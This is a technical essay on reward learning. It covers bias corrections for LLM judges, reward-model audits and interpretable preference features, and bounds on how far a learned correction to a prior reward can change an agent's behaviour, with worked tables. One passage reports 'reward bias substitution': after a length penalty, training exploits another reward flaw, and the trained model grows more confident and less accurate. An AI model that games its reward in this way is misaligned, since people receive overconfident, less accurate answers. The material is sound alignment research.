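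Researchers now use prediction-powered inference to correct language models used as judges. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to measure a judge's systematic error in evaluating ranked documents, and tests the method on a public benchmark and a live product experiment. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that when the judge was substantially biased, confidence intervals based on its raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. Intervals from PPI++, a refined version of the method, contained it about as often as they should.

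PPI++ estimates from the data how much weight, between 0 and 1, to give the judge's scores. A useless judge gets a weight near 0, so with enough labels the method should do no worse than using human labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) evaluated nine statistical tests with this kind of correction in about 3.7 million simulated trials, and the false positive rate stayed close to its intended level. However, the method can do worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few labels, so the paper's software requires at least 15.

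*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes another bias correction and a way to choose which of the judge's verdicts people should check. It finds that a sufficiently accurate judge can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

If an audit finds that a reward favours long responses, the developer can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a public reward model, using three penalty strengths and four random seeds per strength.

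| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also became more confident and answered trivia questions less accurately. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and trivia accuracy didn't change, so the penalty caused both effects.

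Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a developer removes one flaw from a reward, training can exploit another flaw more heavily. They argue that the length penalty discouraged hedging here, and that the reward model scored confident-sounding responses higher. That seems plausible, but the rise in confidence was small compared with the fall in accuracy. Shorter responses may also have been less accurate for other reasons, such as having less room for reasoning.

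They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed audit dataset can always distinguish a successful repair from a substitution, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in it. In their proof, the reward, the repair and the audit data stay the same, and only the reference policy changes. Depending on that policy, the repair succeeds, strengthens another bias, or removes too much.

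An auditor can tell these outcomes apart by training one agent on the original reward and another on the repaired one, then measuring how their responses differ in true reward and in every other unwanted feature. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two unrelated reference policies. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a repair had succeeded without moving the bias to another feature.

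A common repair estimates how much the reward depends on length in the audit data and subtracts that part. This is similar to the post-hoc orthogonalisation we used to remove the prior from the correction, so it has the same weakness. A correction may be orthogonal to the prior on the responses people compared but not on those the trained agent writes.

### Statistical tests of the total reward

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) test whether a reward model's preferences survive changes that shouldn't matter. They start with pairs in which one response is known to be better, and calculate the probability that the reward model assigns to choosing that response. They then recalculate this probability after altering the prompt, for instance by adding typos or an irrelevant web link, or the responses, for instance by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text.

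If the change makes no systematic difference, each pair's probability should be as likely to rise as to fall. The method therefore randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. It also reports the effect size (the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops) and adjusts for the number of tests.

Of 26 public reward models, 21 failed to stay reliable across both kinds of change in ordinary chat. Translation and synonyms caused the most problems. The researchers then used ten of the reward models to train chatbots with altered prompts and responses. The worse a reward model did in the audit, the worse its chatbot tended to do against one trained without the alterations (rank correlation −0.88).

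This is useful evidence about the total reward, but it doesn't show whether the problem is in the prior or the correction. With a frozen prior, an auditor could run the test on both r0 and r0 + g to see whether preference training made the reward more or less fragile. The results would depend somewhat on scale, because multiplying a reward by a large number pushes most probabilities close to 0 or 1, where a change in the reward may barely move them.

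### Describing the labels in readable features

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva et al. study the preference data directly. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then find which features predict people's choices. Reddit users favoured informal responses and jokes, while annotators in two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

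An earlier version of the project, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts explained much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles.

These descriptions cover only the labels, so they don't separate the data's contribution from the prior's. If people favour jokes and the trained reward does too, the pretrained network might have favoured them already. But *What's In My Human Feedback?* usefully distinguishes the preferences a dataset could measure from the ones people expressed. If paired responses never differ in formality, the labels contain no direct evidence about it, and any reward for formality has to come from somewhere else. An auditor could look for such features before deciding where to swap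 the prior.

A reward model's preferences can also differ from the labels it was trained on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses pairs of responses that isolate one feature at a time, such as length. Across the biases it studied, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of evaluations. On average, the biased features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Such pairs show that a reward model favours something people don't, but not whether the bias came from pretraining or from patterns in the preference data. Training different base models on the same labels and testing them on the same pairs would help to distinguish the two.

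## Does limiting the correction limit what the agent does?

If an audit leaves a developer unsure what the correction g contains, the developer could try to limit the damage by keeping g small. This means keeping every value of g between −B and B for some limit B, much as Cao and colleagues keep every value between −1 and 1. How much this restricts the agent depends on how the developer trains it.

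### With a KL penalty

Suppose the developer trains a language model with a KL penalty of weight β. By the formula for the best penalised policy, the prior alone would give a policy π₀ proportional to π_ref · exp(r0/β). The total reward gives a policy π proportional to π_ref · exp((r0 + g)/β). Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) = g(x, y)/β − log M(x)

Here M(x) is the average of exp(g/β) over responses drawn from π₀, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The first term on the right lies between −B/β and B/β. M(x) is an average of numbers between exp(−B/β) and exp(B/β), so log M(x) also lies between −B/β and B/β. The correction therefore can't change the log-probability of any response by more than 2B/β.

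The table shows what this allows when β = 0.1.

| Limit B | Largest change in log-probability | Largest factor by which a probability can change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 490 million |

A factor of 490 million is too large to be a real limit. Suppose the prior's policy would write a particular response once in a billion attempts. If the correction is +1 for that response and −1 for all others, the new policy writes it 33% of the time. With B = 0.1, the new policy would still write it less than once in 100 million attempts.

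The limit has to apply to the whole response. If it applies to each token instead, a limit of B = 0.1 allows a total correction of 20 over a 200-token response, and the bound on the log-probability rises to 400.

A tighter bound holds for the average change if B is small. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows how the KL divergence from a starting policy grows with the weight on the reward, w = 1/β. The rate of growth is w times the variance of the reward under the current policy. If the starting policy is π₀ and the reward is g, this variance is at most B². Adding up the growth from w = 0 to w = 1/β gives

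KL divergence of π from π₀ ≤ B² / (2β²)

With B and β both at 0.1, the new policy's responses have a log-probability that is on average at most 0.5 higher than under π₀, although the log-probability of a single response can change by up to 2. If B is 1 and β stays at 0.1, the bound on the average is 50, which is worse than the simple limit of 20.

### Without a penalty

Now suppose an agent simply maximises its total reward over H steps, without discounting. Let π₀ be the policy with the highest prior return and π the policy with the highest total return. Write J₀ for a policy's expected prior return and J_g for its expected sum of corrections. Since π does at least as well as π₀ on the total,

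J₀(π) + J_g(π) ≥ J₀(π₀) + J_g(π₀)

Rearranging gives

J₀(π₀) − J₀(π) ≤ J_g(π) − J_g(π₀) ≤ 2BH

The last step holds because a sum of H corrections lies between −BH and BH, so two such sums differ by at most 2BH. With B = 1 and H = 100, the agent can lose up to 200 points of prior return.

This worst case can happen. Suppose there are two routes of 100 steps, and the prior gives 2 points per step on the first and nothing on the second. A correction of −1 per step on the first and +1 per step on the second makes both totals 100. The agent may then take the second route, which earns 200 fewer points under the prior.

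The bound is useful if the prior contains a penalty much larger than 2BH. Suppose the prior subtracts 1,000 points for a crash and otherwise gives every policy the same return. If the loss is at most 200, the correction can raise the chance of a crash by at most 20 percentage points. Reducing B to 0.05 lowers that limit to one percentage point.

In Cao and colleagues' 500-step robot-arm tasks, the bound with B = 1 allows the agent to lose up to 1,000 points, but returns under the hand-written priors could hardly differ by more than 500. The bound therefore rules out nothing, which fits the finding that a correction could overturn a reversed prior.

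### A tiny correction can flip a near-tie

An agent's behaviour can change completely with only a small loss in prior return. Suppose the prior gives one route a return of 10.00 and another 9.99. A correction of −0.01 to the first and +0.01 to the second swaps these numbers. An agent that always took the first route now always takes the second, losing 0.01 in prior return.

If two rewards never differ by more than B at any step, their optimal values differ by at most B/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. But the best action can change abruptly if several actions are tied or nearly tied. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses these abrupt changes.

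Whether a jump does harm depends on what the prior leaves out. If the second route passes a school and the prior counts only travel time, a loss of 0.01 is a poor measure of how much worse that route really is. Jumps can also be useful. Xu points out that if a reward counts only correct answers, a small bonus for the right format can decide between equally correct answers.

A KL penalty makes the change gradual. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that takes each route half the time, the same correction would reduce the first route's share from 52.5% to 47.5%. Xu proves a similar result for entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. The drawback is that the agent sometimes takes actions with a lower reward.

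### A huge correction can be harmless

A large correction can also leave the optimal policy unchanged. The delivery robot's correction of +4 for pick-ups and −4 for deliveries did so because it was potential-based shaping, and the same would be true of +1,000 and −1,000. A limit of 1 on the correction's size would forbid both.

Under the same limit, a correction of at most 0.02 could reverse a prior whose values run from −0.01 to 0.01. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, make the same point about measuring the distance between rewards by squared differences. Two rewards can be far apart by this measure and rank all policies identically, or be very close and rank them in opposite orders.

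### Distances that ignore harmless changes

A better measure would compare the prior with the total reward and ignore changes that don't affect which policies are best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed one called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first replaces each reward R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

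The average is over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently from distributions the developer chooses. Adding a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so the standard version stays the same.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

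distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For single responses, the only shaping is an additive constant, so the distance between the prior and total rewards depends only on their correlation. In the running example, the prior rewards of A, B and C were 2, 1 and 0, and the total rewards were 2.5, 2 and 0 with κ = 1. With equal weights, the correlation is 0.945 and the distance is 0.17. Changing κ only rescales the total, so the distance is 0.17 for every positive κ, even though the correction changes a great deal. Preferences can therefore determine how far the total reward is from the prior without determining the correction. The distance still depends on how the responses are weighted, as the projection did.

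Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward. Applied to a prior and a total reward, their theorem gives

loss in prior return ≤ 16 · K · ‖r0‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖r0‖ is the size of the prior reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. If every transition gets equal weight, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ‖r0‖ and the distance could reach 64 million. The theorem shows that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but the bound may be too large to be useful for a particular correction.

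EPIC is designed not to depend on how the environment works, because an agent may later meet a different one. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but a learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent correctly goes to A until someone blocks the way there, and then it goes to C, the worst option. A test in the original environment would not reveal this mistake.

EPIC's drawback is that it uses rewards for transitions that can't happen in the training environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are often inaccurate on these transitions. Preferences don't determine the correction on them either, so part of the EPIC distance may reflect how the network happens to extrapolate.

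### The guarantee from STARC

Skalse and colleagues designed a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison) that take the environment into account. Each one involves three steps:

1. Remove shaping, along with any change to the rewards for different next states that leaves the average reward for each state and action the same.
2. Divide each result by its size, to remove the scale.
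3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The first step can use any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. It replaces the reward for each state and action with

average of [R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V is the expected return of that fixed policy from each state, and S′ is the next state.

A STARC distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For larger distances d, take any two policies π₁ and π₂ such that the total reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

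J₀(π₁) − J₀(π₂) ≤ U · (highest possible J₀ − lowest possible J₀) · d

The constant U depends on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the two rewards. If U were 5, a distance of 0.01 would limit the loss to 5% of the range of prior returns. This limit holds even if the agent doesn't find the best policy, because it covers any policy change that doesn't lower the return under the total reward.

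There is also a lower bound: for some pair of policies that the total reward ranks this way, the loss is at least another positive constant times the same range and distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC gives neither guarantee for the loss as a share of the range of possible returns. A reward can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return, so EPIC's bound may exceed the largest possible loss.

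Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. Distance was harder to estimate in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movements. A reward that differed from the original only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the reversed reward. The estimates ranked the rewards sensibly, but a developer who used them to enforce a limit would reject harmless corrections.

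STARC is also a poor fit for training with a KL penalty, because it ignores scale. Multiplying the prior by 20 gives a reward at STARC distance zero from the original, but has the same effect on the trained policy as cutting β from 0.1 to 0.005. The bound of 2B/β is more relevant for such training.

### From a size limit to a set of possible values

A limit on the correction can also narrow down what the data leave open. Statisticians have used this idea for simulators. Plumlee (2019), in *Computer model calibration with confidence and consistency*, gives up on a single estimate of the calibration parameter θ and constructs a set of plausible values. As Sung and Tuo describe it, the method works roughly as follows:

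1. Assume a limit on the size of the discrepancy δ, using a norm that also penalises wiggliness.
2. For each θ, find the allowed δ that brings the simulator's output plus δ closest to the measurements.
3. Keep θ if the remaining error is small enough to be measurement noise.

In step 2, the method allows only those discrepancies for which θ would be the best-fitting setting. If the assumed limit is correct, the set contains the best-fitting θ with a chosen probability, such as 95%, however few measurements there are. With enough data, the set excludes all other values. For O'Hagan's machine with friction, the target would be the best-fitting slope of 0.565, not the true slope of 0.65.

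A simpler version, without the best-fit requirement, works when the choice sensitivity κ is unknown. The table shows which values remain possible in the running example if the correction must lie between −B and B after adding the constant that most helps it meet that limit.

| Limit B | Possible κ | Correction to A, relative to C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | – |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.11 to 2.08 | −0.8 to 0.25 |
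| 0.5 | 1 to 2.5 | −1 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 or more | −2 to 1.75 |

No correction within a limit of 0.25 reproduces people's choices, so the data can rule out a limit that is too tight, but not one that is too loose. A limit of 0.3 appears to determine κ exactly, but this precision comes entirely from assuming that limit. If a developer raised it to 0.4, they could no longer tell whether the prior had overrated or underrated A relative to C.

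### Choosing the best worst case

When several rewards fit the data, developers usually pick one and treat it as the truth. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead propose making the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit, which they call the feasible set.

In the paper's example, Alice assigns unknown values to balls, squares and triangles on a road. The task is to estimate how much more return she would get from a policy that always steers right than from one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback leave a feasible set of rewards for which the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A reward picked arbitrarily from the set could give an error of up to 1.64.

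The feasible set includes both positive and negative differences, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers. Robust choice shows how large the error could be, but it doesn't supply the missing information. A developer can use the size of the possible error to decide whether to collect more feedback before acting.

The same approach could guide an agent when nobody has compared an option with any other. Response E in the prior-swapping example is one such option. With κ = 1 and all rewards relative to C, response A has a total of 2.5, and the prior gives E a reward of 3. If the correction to E can be anything between −1 and 1, E's total lies between 2 and 4.

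| Decision | Loss if E is worth 2 | Loss if E is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always choose E | 0.5 | 0 |
| Choose E 75% of the time | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Mixing the two responses has the smallest worst-case loss. But a developer who cared instead about the lowest possible reward would always choose A, which is certain to give 2.5. So the developer has to decide which worst case matters.

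KL-penalised training already includes a form of the second kind of caution. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that the penalty is equivalent to preparing for an opponent who changes the reward within certain limits. The opponent's worst change lowers the reward of each action by β log(π/π_ref), which is the implicit reward from DPO. So the further the agent raises an action's probability above the reference policy's, the more cautious it becomes about that action.

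### The same limit protects good priors and bad ones

All these bounds measure departures from the prior, so they are reassuring only if the prior is good. In the traffic example, the prior gave blocking the on-ramp a return of 8 and merging a return of 5, but people preferred merging 88% of the time. The next table shows the most a correction can do for merging when the correction to each trajectory's return is limited.

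| Limit | Total for blocking | Total for merging | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | Blocking |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | Merging |
| 2.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | Merging |

With a limit of 1, no number of preferences can repair the reward. A limit of 2 is enough to change the agent's choice, but the total reward then predicts that people prefer merging only 73% of the time. Matching their actual choices requires a limit of 2.5.

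Suppose instead that the prior is right to put one option 3 points above another and the preference labels are wrong. A limit of 1 prevents the labels from reversing the choice, while a limit of 2 doesn't. The calculation is the same whether the prior or the labels are right, so a single limit can't block the harmful reversal and still allow the useful one.

Cao and colleagues rescale large priors so that the correction can still repair them, but this also weakens any large penalty that the designer put in the prior on purpose.

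A developer who has some idea of where the prior is reliable can do better. The traffic designer might trust the penalty for crashes but not the reward for speed. If the penalty for a crash is 50 points, limiting the correction to 2.5 points per trajectory allows the on-ramp repair but can't make a certain crash preferable to a safe trip whose prior return is similar apart from the penalty. The developer could also forbid corrections to the crash penalty and allow larger ones elsewhere.

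Corrections that cluster at the limit may mean the limit is too tight, but error-free labels can also push them there. The developer can check by raising the limit, retraining, and comparing how well the two rewards predict new human choices.
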